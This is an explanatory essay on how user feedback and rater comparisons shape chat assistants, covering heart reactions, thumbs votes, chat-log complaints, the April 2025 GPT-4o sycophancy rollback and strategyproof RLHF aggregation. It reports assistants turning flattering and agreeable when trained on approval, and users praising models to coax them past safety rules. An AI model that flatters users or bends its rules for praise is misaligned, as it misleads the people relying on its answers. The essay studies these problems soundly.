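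| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% | – |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to about 280 more per million prompts. The retrained assistants sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also said goodbye a lot, because people often end a conversation with a heart, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye several times in a row to a user typing gibberish. Both retrained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

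A heart at the end of a chat may just be a way of saying goodbye. People who send one because leaving without it would feel rude are performing, in a small way, for the chatbot. Others send one because they were touched by what it wrote. Han and colleagues didn't ask users why they sent hearts, and the reward model learns the same thing from both kinds.

Hearts seem to indicate something about whether people like the assistant. New users whose share of hearted messages was ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the assistant in the second week. This is only a correlation, and people who like chatbots in general might both send more hearts and come back more often.

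Hearts don't measure accuracy, and the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave the assistant lower scores for refusing a request, even when refusing was right, because people seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses them. Removing such examples from the data barely helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on the safety reward model to counteract the penalty.

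### Who votes, and what silence hides

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes can reach training by a similar route. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) reports that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' feedback on false answers, together with other labelled data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than GPT-3.5 to invent facts.

Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. About 76% said they had voted thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written comments. These figures don't measure the share of all users who give feedback, because the researchers sought people who had given some. Daily users were more likely to vote, and people who had already used other AI tools were more likely to write comments. Among the 78 who hadn't used any of these features, the most common reason was not knowing about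 them.

The 152 people who had written comments most often gave "contribute to AI development" as their main reason. This is the teaching motive, and people can have it without performing, as when they report a mistake to help the developers and describe it exactly as they see it. The motive distorts the data only if people exaggerate to make their feedback more effective, and the survey didn't ask about that.

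More recent interviews suggest that people who don't give feedback mostly have practical reasons. Sharma and colleagues talked to 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used chatbots for complex work. These users said that when an answer was bad, they repeated the request, started a new chat, tried another chatbot or did the job themselves. Several found it hard to explain what was wrong, and one gave no feedback because they were still learning from the answer. The five less experienced users mostly hadn't realised that they could give feedback, and one said that ChatGPT had never asked for any.

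Missing votes distort ratings when the share of users who stay silent depends on the answer. If that share were the same for every answer, a company would only have less data. Suppose a company shows a warm answer, A, to 1,000 users and a blunt answer, B, to another 1,000. Of the users pleased with either answer, 10% vote thumbs-up. Of those displeased, 10% vote thumbs-down on B but only 2% do so on A, perhaps because it feels unkind after such a friendly reply.

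| | Warm answer A | Blunt answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased users | 600 | 700 |
| Thumbs-up votes | 60 | 70 |
| Displeased users | 400 | 300 |
| Thumbs-down votes | 8 | 30 |
| Approval among voters | 60 ÷ 68 = 88% | 70 ÷ 100 = 70% |

A company that went by approval would choose A by a wide margin, although B pleased more people. Everyone who voted did so honestly, and the error comes entirely from the 392 people who disliked the warm answer but didn't vote.

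The company would have ranked A and B correctly if it had counted only thumbs-up votes per 1,000 users, since A got 60 and B got 70. Meta's reward model works roughly like this, because it treats every message without a heart as a 0. But counting this way helps only if pleased users vote equally often for both answers. If A's warmth led 15% of the users it pleased to give a thumbs-up, A would get 90 and rank first again.

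The voting rates here are invented. Courtesy could produce rates like these, but people may also give a friendly answer fewer thumbs-down votes because it annoyed them less, even if it didn't help them.

Researchers are also trying to infer preferences without votes. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 online workers as they read chatbots' answers, and used webcams to estimate where on the screen they were looking. A reward model that used these signals predicted the workers' preferences with 64% accuracy, compared with 55% for one that used only the text. This avoids the problem of people not voting, at least until they learn about the tracking and start to manage their scrolling, as many TikTok users say they do.

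### Complaints in chat logs

Unlike a vote, an angry message has to be recognised as feedback before it can be used in training. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. They counted four kinds of complaint: rewording the request, pointing out that the answer was wrong, explaining how to correct it, and asking for something that was missing. Later in conversations, more than half of users' messages contained feedback, and hardly any of it was praise.

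This is hard to reconcile with the collection of ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback. Part of the difference probably comes from how feedback is defined. Someone who rephrases a question has told the chatbot something, but many people wouldn't call that feedback.

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini label conversations, since a million are too many to label by hand. On the conversations they had labeled themselves, it found only 36% of the feedback they had found, and about 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. People may not be much better at judging whether a conversation went well. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on an OpenAI study of its users, Thoughtful Technologist points out that the people who rated conversation quality for the study hardly agreed with one another. They scored 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected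 by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The developer then has to turn the complaint into training data. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model rewrite each unsatisfactory answer using the user's complaint, then trained smaller models on the rewritten answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on answers the stronger model wrote from scratch without seeing the complaint. Using the complaints seemed to make the smaller models worse at long, complex questions. One small model scored 24.5 after training on the complaint-based answers and 28.7 after training on the others.

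Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, dispute the conclusion that user feedback is too noisy to be much use. They think the problem is the AI judges that researchers use to compare answers. In one test, they planted mistakes in good answers, such as dropping the condition from a database command so that it deleted every account instead of just the inactive ones. Another test used complaints from real conversations. In both, they asked models to improve an answer with or without seeing a complaint about it.

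In tests with real complaints, a large model dealt with the problem 89% of the time when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For a small model the figures were 53% and 26%. An AI judge then compared the two answers in cases where only the one written with the complaint had dealt with the problem. It correctly rated that answer better in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's.

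The figures for real conversations are less reliable than they look, because another AI model judged whether each answer had dealt with the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (0.24 on the scale just described, against 0.81 for the planted mistakes). But the results for the planted mistakes pointed in the same direction, so it seems fair to conclude that complaints often contain real information and that some of the noise comes from how researchers measure improvement.

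A complaint can also be sincere and informative but still teach a model the wrong lesson. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe, then objects that it should be vegan. A model that learned from this complaint would give everyone vegan pasta recipes. The researchers used a model to sort complaints from real conversations, and it labeled only 48% as ones that should apply to every user who asked the same question.

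The clearest examples of performing in these logs involve praise. Liu and colleagues compared conversations from a site where people test chatbots against each other with conversations from a free chatbot used for everyday tasks. On the everyday chatbot, the requests that led to praise were better written than average, as expected if users were thanking it for a good answer to a serious question. On the testing site, they were worse than average. When the researchers read those requests, they found many users trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praising it to encourage it to go further.

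These users wanted what they praised, so their praise wasn't exactly false. But they gave it to change what the chatbot did next. A developer who trained a model to repeat whatever earned praise would teach it to break its rules. Liu and colleagues don't say how many users did this.

### Praise and anger as tools

Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reported a finding that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. One person Sharma and colleagues interviewed said, "I usually yell at it three or four times first", and then started a new chat if that didn't work. The yelling could be a tactic or a way to vent frustration, and the user may not know which.

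People may gain something by expressing emotion to a chat assistant. In *How Human Is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked people with supervisory jobs to imagine that they worked for a toy company whose product had made children ill. Participants had GPT-4o write a public statement of about 400 words, then asked it twice to improve the statement. The researchers randomly assigned them to tell the model it could be proud of its answer, express anger at it, tell it that it should be ashamed, or stay neutral. Four raters who didn't know the group assignments scored how much the statement had improved, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (substantially).

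| Tone of the request | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Praise | 3.70 |
| Anger | 3.53 |
| Blame | 3.32 |
| Neutral | 2.84 |

Praise and anger both did significantly better than a neutral tone. The difference between blame and neutral could easily be due to chance. The analysis covers 131 of the 200 people recruited, mainly because 64 hadn't asked for the kind of statement the task required. The study also tested only one task with one model, which OpenAI has since replaced several times, so today's assistants may not respond to praise in the same way.

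In a second task, the model advised on whether the company should warn its customers if doing so might bankrupt it. The results are unclear because the overall differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance, and the paper's abstract doesn't match its results section. According to the abstract, anger made the model give less weight to the company's interests, and blame made it give more weight to the public's. According to the results section, anger made it stress the public interest less, and blame made it stress the company's interests less.

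The first task matters more for feedback. People in the praise group told the model to be proud of a statement while asking it to improve that statement. Software that searched chat logs for positive feedback might well count the first draft as a success. If enough users discovered that compliments get better work out of an assistant, more of the praise in the logs would be for answers that people wanted changed.

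Bernays and colleagues told people which emotion to express, so their experiment suggests only that users have a reason to fake emotions for a chatbot.

Expressing emotions to the chatbot also had some effect on how participants wrote afterwards. When they answered an email from a subordinate who had forgotten to test a product, those who had blamed the chatbot wrote more hostile replies than those who had praised it. Neither group is reported to have differed from the neutral group, so it's unclear whether blame increased hostility or praise reduced it.

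There is some evidence that people change how they talk to chatbots without a researcher asking them to. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in the second half of 2025 on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Some users tried to get franker answers by adopting a positive or commanding tone. Others pretended to be a different person to see if the answer changed. One user who was planning a startup with ChatGPT deliberately proposed bad business ideas to see if it would object, and it didn't.

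All of these people were performing. A log of the founder's conversation, for example, would contain proposals that the founder considered foolish. But people who discuss ChatGPT on Reddit are probably more inclined to experiment with it than most, and nobody checked their accounts of what they did.

### Counting swear words

A company can also record users' anger without using it to train anything. When the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, leaked, developers found that it checks messages for phrases such as "wtf" and "this sucks". Futurism's *Rage Counter* quotes one of them, Rahat Chowdhury, as saying that a match doesn't change the assistant's behavior and only marks the message as negative in the company's usage statistics.

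The check compares messages with a simple list of text patterns. Another developer, Alex Kim, told Scientific American that running a language model on every message would cost too much, and described the count as "a product health metric" for tracking whether frustration rises or falls between releases. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology was more concerned about what happens to such information once a company has it.

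Even so, the count could influence later models indirectly, since a company that saw swearing go up after a release would presumably want to change something. A list of swear words misses furious people who stay polite and counts people who swear cheerfully. Until the leak, users had no reason to swear in order to be counted. Some who have read about it may now swear in the hope that Anthropic will notice, but there is no evidence either way.

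Researchers have counted the votes, complaints and compliments that people give chat assistants, but none of the studies described here compared what users told an assistant with what they privately thought of its answers. Without that comparison, it's impossible to say how much of the feedback is performed. *AI Should Not Only Be Helpful. It Should Be Contingent* (Compton and Nagendran, 2026) lists whether users learn to adapt their behaviour to an AI among the questions still to be answered. The older experiments on politeness to computers don't settle that question, because their main result has held up badly.

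### What a little warmth is worth

Performing could matter a great deal even if it only nudged people's choices. Suppose that, in Bradley and Terry's formula, the warm answer A deserves a score 0.3 lower than the blunt answer B. People who compare the two honestly will choose A

1 / (1 + exp(0.3)) = 43% of the time.

Equal politeness to both answers cancels out, so an extra 0.5 for each would leave A at 43%. But suppose only the warm answer gets the extra 0.5. The gap becomes −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, and A now wins

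1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) = 55% of the time.

The reward model will score A higher than B if as few as about one in five of the people who prefer B choose A instead. A language model trained on that reward model will then learn to be warm at the expense of whatever made B better.

Raters who enjoy warmth and sincerely think it makes an answer better by 0.5 would produce the same records. Both kinds of rater choose A 55% of the time, and the reward model is trained only on their choices.

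### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known mistake with user feedback is open to both readings. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions given to the model before every chat, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

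The update combined several changes, including to how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier chats, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI had thought each change beneficial on its own. It concluded that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

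Before the model's release, some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so the company decided to trust the users.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the votes from that of the other changes. Meta's results make the explanation more believable, because Meta changed only the weight on hearts, and the assistant became gushier as that weight increased. The companies used different signals and models, but in both cases rewarding users' approval seems to have changed the assistant's personality more than the quality of its help.

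Some ChatGPT users may have voted for flattery out of politeness. But people like being told that they are right, and anyone who gave a thumbs-up because the answer pleased them was reporting their reaction accurately. The trial before the launch offers a small clue that users sincerely liked the answers. Besides votes and side-by-side choices, OpenAI looked at how much people used the new version, and people seem unlikely to use a chatbot more just to be polite to it. However, the company didn't say what each measure showed on its own. The episode is good evidence that approval can mislead a developer, but it provides no evidence that users were performing.

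Noshin and colleagues found that some Reddit users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation went to ChatGPT because they sincerely wanted affirmation, and valued it as emotional support. Others found the compliments maddening, and one complained of wanting to scream at every reply that opened by praising the question. These posts date from months after OpenAI withdrew the update, so restoring the old version evidently didn't end the flattery or the demand for it.

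OpenAI said it would start testing for sycophancy before each release, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when users seemed happy, and give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It can do all this without knowing whether users were being polite, but some other remedies depend on why people gave high ratings. If people vote thumbs-up to avoid being rude, a developer could ask for ratings outside the chat and make it clear that the assistant will never see them. That wouldn't help with people who love being flattered, but the developer could ask them a week later whether the advice had worked out, when the pleasure of the compliment should have worn off. This would still miss users who took bad advice and haven't yet found out.

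## Training a model on raters who report strategically

Some raters whose comparisons train a model may care more about how the finished model behaves than about any single comparison, and they can bring the model closer to what they want by misreporting. Listeners who skip songs they like do something similar, but mainly to change their own playlists, whereas a rater who succeeds changes the model for everyone.

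### Three raters and a warmth setting

Suppose three raters are deciding how warm a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana wants 2, Ben wants 4 and Cleo wants 9.

| Rule | Ana reports | Ben reports | Cleo reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, honest raters | 2 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Average, strategic raters | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Median, honest raters | 2 | 4 | 9 | 4 |

If the developer averages honest reports, the chatbot's warmth is 5. Ana finds that too warm, so she reports 0, and Cleo finds it too cold, so she reports 10. Ben can then get the warmth of 4 he wants by reporting 2, because (0 + 2 + 10) ÷ 3 = 4. Nobody can now do better by changing their report, because Ben has what he wants and Ana and Cleo are already at the ends of the scale.

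The median, or middle report, is strategyproof here because it gives none of them a reason to lie. Ana wants a lower result, but if she reported 0, Ben's 4 would still be in the middle, and if she reported more than 4, the median would rise. Cleo could only lower the median, when she wants it higher. Ben already has the result he wants.

However, the median doesn't minimize the total squared distance from what the three people want. At a warmth of 4, the squared distances add up to 4 + 0 + 25 = 29. At 5, they add up to 9 + 1 + 16 = 26, the lowest possible total. But averaging gives 5 only if the raters report honestly. If they don't, averaging also gives 4, and the developer is left with a false record of what the raters want.

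### How raters can manipulate RLHF

A real model has many qualities besides warmth, and raters usually compare answers instead of choosing numbers. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze this more general problem. In their model, each rater gives every feature of an answer a weight, positive or negative. With two features, the reward a rater gets from an answer is

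reward = (weight on usefulness × usefulness) + (weight on warmth × warmth)

Each rater compares a fixed set of pairs of answers. Honest raters follow Bradley and Terry's formula, so they choose an answer more often the more they prefer it. A strategic rater chooses as though they had different weights, because they want the finished model to give answers with a high reward by their true weights. The developer wants the highest average reward across all raters.

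Raters never state how strongly they feel, so the developer has to infer it from how consistently they choose. A rater whose rewards for two answers differ by 1 picks the one they prefer about 73% of the time, and a rater whose rewards differ by 3 picks it about 95%. A rater can therefore exaggerate a preference just by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would.

Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two raters and two possible answers. Say Dan cares only about usefulness and Eva only about warmth.

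| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Dan's true reward | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Eva's true reward | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dan's reward if he pretends to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if Dan pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If Dan and Eva both report honestly, a developer who maximizes their total reward trains the model to give answer A. If Dan pretends to dislike warmth, the developer trains it to give answer B instead. Dan's true reward then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Eva's falls from 0.5 to 0.

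A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater. Dan can make himself look like the worst-off rater under A by pretending that A is worthless to him. The method is meant to protect people who would lose out, but it gives all raters a reason to claim they are among them.

One rater who lies can make a much worse answer win. Suppose four raters care about usefulness, with a weight of 0.25 each, and a fifth cares only about warmth, with a weight of 1. Answer A scores 0.9 on usefulness and 0 on everything else. Answer B scores 0.01 on warmth and 0.95 on emoji, which no rater cares about. If everyone reports honestly, A's total is 4 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.9 and B's is 0.01. If the fifth rater instead claims to care only about emoji, with a weight of 1, B's total becomes 0.95 and it wins. The true total falls from 0.9 to 0.01, while the fifth rater gains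 0.01.

This example is a simplified version of a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the achievable reward. But if the other four raters each had a weight of 1 on usefulness, A's total would be 3.6, and the fifth rater couldn't reverse the result by claiming a weight of 1 on emoji.

### What a strategyproof method gives up

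Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove a limit on strategyproof methods, which give raters no incentive to misreport. Without further assumptions, any such method with k raters will in the worst case achieve at most 1/k of the best possible total reward, even with unlimited data.

The proof treats RLHF as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s. Under this theorem, if at least three options can win, the only strategyproof voting rule is to let one fixed voter decide. Allowing chance loosens this only slightly, because a strategyproof rule must then pick at random among rules where one fixed voter decides and rules that always choose between the same two options.

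Suppose ten raters each have a favorite answer worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, and all ten value a compromise answer at 0.99. The compromise is worth 9.9 in total. A dictator, whether fixed or drawn by lot, would pick their favorite answer, which is worth only 1 in total. A rule restricted to two answers does badly when both are bad.

The theorem assumes that voters may rank the options in any order, so it doesn't apply to the median in the warmth example, where someone who wants 2 will presumably also prefer 4 over 9. If every rater has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it, the median is strategyproof. A method for RLHF needs some similar restriction on raters' preferences.

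### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best model for any set of weights then maximizes each feature with a positive weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. Raters are therefore voting on whether the model should have more or less of each feature, and they have no reason to lie in a vote between two options.

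Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons, by finding the weights that make those choices most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Work out a range of weights around each estimate that probably contains the true ones.
3. For every combination of weights within these ranges, take the median across raters, one feature at a time.
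4. Rate each possible model by its reward under the least favourable of these medians, and choose the model with the highest rating.

Steps 2 and 4 are the pessimistic part, which protects the developer from relying on estimates that might be wrong. Step 3 discourages exaggeration by using the median. Suppose three raters' weights on warmth are +2, −1 and −2. The average is about −0.33, so a developer who used it would make the model cold. The rater who likes warmth could raise the average to about +0.33 by exaggerating her weight to +4, but the median would still be −1.

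If the developer knew everyone's reported weights exactly, this method would be fully strategyproof. In practice the estimates contain errors, so a rater who likes warmth only slightly might exaggerate to make sure that the developer doesn't mistake the preference for dislike. Leaving out a logarithm, the most that a rater can gain by lying is

constant × coverage × √(d ÷ n)

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons each rater makes. The coverage term is larger when a rater's comparisons say little about some of the ways the model might turn out. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain. Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the remaining exaggeration is harmless, because it makes a rater's true likes and dislikes easier to read.

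The method's total reward can fall short of the best possible by up to

constant × √(d ÷ k) + constant × coverage × k × √(d ÷ n)

The first part shrinks as the number of raters, k, grows, but the second part grows unless each rater also makes more comparisons. Going from 10 raters to 20 without increasing the second part would take four times as many comparisons from each person, or eight times as many in total. This is an upper limit, so a developer might need fewer.

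The first part also depends on the median getting closer to the average as more people join. That happens when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters put a weight of −1 on some feature and 40% put +4. The average is +1, so the developer should provide more of the feature, but the median will stay at −1 no matter how many raters join.

Developers also probably can't change one feature at a time. A chatbot that refuses more dangerous requests will probably refuse some harmless ones too, and it may be hard to make a very warm one blunt. Ben doesn't fit the model either, because a single weight on warmth can represent a preference for more warmth or for less, but not a preference for a level of 4. The developer could add warmth squared as another feature, but it couldn't vary independently of warmth.

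### Standard RLHF as an election

Standard RLHF pools all raters' comparisons and gives each answer a single score, whereas the methods discussed so far estimate each rater's preferences separately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the pooled scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the probability that a rater prefers it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

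The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that developers have only a sparse sample of comparisons and need a reward model that generalizes to new prompts, which obscures the underlying voting rule.

Voters can gain by lying under a Borda count. Suppose three raters rank answer A first, B second and C third, while two others rank B first, A second and C third.

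| Answer | Borda count if everyone is honest | Borda count if B's two supporters lie |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 |

With honest raters, A beats B 60% of the time and always beats C, so its average win rate is 0.8. B's supporters already choose B whenever they can. To make B win, they pretend that C is better than A. This is their only lie, so a developer who checked every vote involving B would find nothing wrong.

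The Borda count can also go wrong when everyone is honest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college, and whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that reading about it leaves 80% of users worse off by 1 point each and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. Users gain 3.2 points on average, but answers that mention the grant lose 80% of their comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. If low-income students dishonestly voted against good rival answers to keep the information in, the chatbot might become more useful overall.

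Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about pooled RLHF. They prove that it can be strategyproof if raters can only pick a side in each comparison, without conveying how strongly they feel, and the trained model faces the same mix of choices that the raters did. The model then affects people as if it settled each choice by picking a rater at random and doing what that rater would do. If B's supporters pretended to prefer C to A, they would get C instead of A more often and lose more from this than they gained elsewhere.

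The two results differ because they assume different uses of the scores. In the Borda example, the developer looks for the single answer with the highest score, so anything that lowers A's score helps B. In the analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model chooses between two answers with probabilities that reflect how the raters divided. Real chatbots are probably somewhere in between, because developers train them to produce high-scoring answers but usually limit how far training can move them from the original model.

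Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that pooled RLHF stops being strategyproof if raters can convey how strongly they feel. Every rater then gains by exaggerating, and would always gain slightly more by exaggerating further.

Letting a randomly chosen rater decide each question is always strategyproof, meaning that raters can't gain by misreporting their preferences. A developer can usually train one model to have the same average effect. In the worst case, where a few people care intensely about something and most others mildly want the opposite, this method loses almost all of the achievable benefit. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the loss using real choices about kidney transplants, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 people. In these datasets, the method lost only a limited share of the possible benefit. They assumed the recorded choices were honest,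 so they measured the benefit lost by making the method strategyproof but not how much lying this would prevent.

### Weighting raters by their record

Another approach is to give more influence to raters who have been right before. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, have each rater report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer releases the model, finds out which answer customers preferred, and updates the rater's weight:

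new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The developer sets α, which controls how quickly mistakes reduce a rater's weight. Every rater's weight falls over time, but accurate raters' weights fall more slowly.

Suppose a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that customers will prefer the first answer. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 1, it rises to 0.4. She keeps the most influence by reporting exactly what she believes.

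A careless scoring rule would reward raters for exaggerating. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) describes one that gives a weight of 1 for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 for one within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who thinks the outcome has a 0.6 chance of being 1 would expect a weight of 0.3 if she reported 0.6, but 0.6 if she reported 0.8 or more.

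In both papers, Hao and Duan assume that raters want as much weight as possible, whereas Ana wants a particular result. Wanting weight undermines even the median. In the 2024 paper, each rater wants the developer to pick their report as the median, so they all end up reporting the same number, which may not be what any of them believes. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume instead that raters care about the final model, which seems a better description of someone with strong opinions about how AI should behave. Hao and Duan's assumption makes more sense if raters' pay depends on their weight.

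Hao and Duan prove that their method's average error approaches that of the best rater, but the guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With five raters and 100 rounds, it allows an average squared error up to 0.27 worse than the best rater's, while someone who always reported 0.5 would have an error of 0.25. Lowering that limit to 0.027 would take 10,000 rounds, or almost 200 years at the weekly pace Hao and Duan give as an example. The method did much better than the guarantee in their simulations, but they generated the raters' preferences and the correct answers at random.

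The method also needs a correct answer to compare reports with. For their 2026 paper, Hao and Duan chose tasks that have one, such as judging whether a road is congested, which road sensors can check later. They note that this kind of check isn't available for general crowdsourcing tasks, such as those on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some existing systems instead estimate reliability by assuming that the majority is probably right, but then raters can gain influence by guessing what the majority will say.

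On questions of taste, the closest thing to a correct answer is what most customers like. A low-income student who kept recommending the Pell Grant information would look inaccurate and lose influence. To keep her influence, she would have to predict what richer students want rather than report what she wants. Developers could instead pay raters according to how their reports relate to other people's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions payment schemes of this kind that can encourage honesty about subjective matters even when there is no correct answer to check.

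### Do paid raters care, and could they steer?

These theories assume that raters want to influence the model, but there is little evidence about how many paid raters do. Hao and Duan cite findings that many Mechanical Turk workers lie on screening questions, for example about their experience or the devices they own. But those workers lie to get better-paid tasks. Once accepted, they may care more about finishing quickly than about how a company's chatbot turns out.

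Some of the paid players in the ultimatum game experiments seemed to care what an AI learned, but they had no employer telling them what to teach. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) points out that annotators sometimes have the job of extending the designers' preferences to new cases. A rater told to favour short answers isn't misreporting when they choose one they dislike.

People affected by a model have a stronger motive to influence it. The food donation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used came from 19 people with a stake in 412 Food Rescue, a food charity, who compared possible recipients. They could well exaggerate to get more food for the people they serve. But each person made only 45 comparisons, based on seven features. The formula for the gain from lying under the pessimistic median includes the square root of features divided by comparisons, which here is √(7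 ÷ 45), or about 0.39. To make that term ten times smaller, each person would need to make 4,500 comparisons.

Chatbot users also have a stake in the result, and most of them supply even less data. *Users as Annotators* (2025) notes that earlier work on raters' incentives typically assumes the raters are contracted professionals. Professionals can each make thousands of comparisons, but they probably have less reason than users to care about the result.

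Raters who do care may not know how to influence the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but few can be expected to understand it. What they need to know also depends on the lie. Ana only has to know that most people want a warmer chatbot than she does, whereas Ben has to predict the other two reports. B's supporters need to know that A is the main rival and that a vote for C will hurt A. In the Kenyan phone experiment, people who had to guess a secret scoring rule tended to change their behaviour in the wrong direction.

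A strategyproof method saves honest raters from having to guess how best to report, but only if they believe it works. Someone who has never heard of the pessimistic median may exaggerate out of habit. This usually does little harm, because a median doesn't change when a rating moves further away from it on the same side.

Many raters may not have a settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harmfulness judgement for 18.6% of prompts. Even careful people are sometimes inconsistent. In the kidney data, respondents gave different answers to identical questions 6.9% of the time. A strategyproof method removes a reason to lie about preferences, but it can't give raters a settled preference if they don't have one.

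### Politeness and fear

Making a method strategyproof won't stop people from misreporting out of politeness. Ana has nothing to gain from lying when the developer uses the median, because she cares only about the result. A polite rater also cares about the act of rating. If Ben reports 6 instead of 4 because he doesn't want to seem cold, the median rises from 4 to 6, and he accepts a worse chatbot in order to feel courteous. If the developer had used the average and the other raters had still reported honestly, Ben's change would have raised the result only from 5 to 5.67.

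The median protects against some politeness. If Cleo, who already wants a very warm chatbot, politely reports 10 instead of 9, the median doesn't change. But it can't correct for politeness that most raters share. If all three raters added 1 to their reports, the median would rise by 1, just like the average.

Weighting raters by how well they have predicted customers' reactions could make ratings less polite, since a rater who kept praising friendly answers that customers disliked would lose influence. This works only if customers are franker than raters. If customers also give friendly answers a thumbs-up to be kind, the method will reward the most polite raters for predicting those reactions correctly.

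Fear may be harder to deal with, because some of these methods could make it worse. Pooled RLHF doesn't require a record of who made which comparison. The pessimistic median requires linking all of a person's comparisons to estimate their weights, and Hao and Duan's method keeps a running score for every rater. A contractor who worries about losing work for criticizing the company's model would have more reason to hide their opinion if the company kept these records. The company could use pseudonyms to let its researchers group a person's comparisons without knowing who made them. But if a rater's score affects their pay, somebody at the company will still need to know whose it is.
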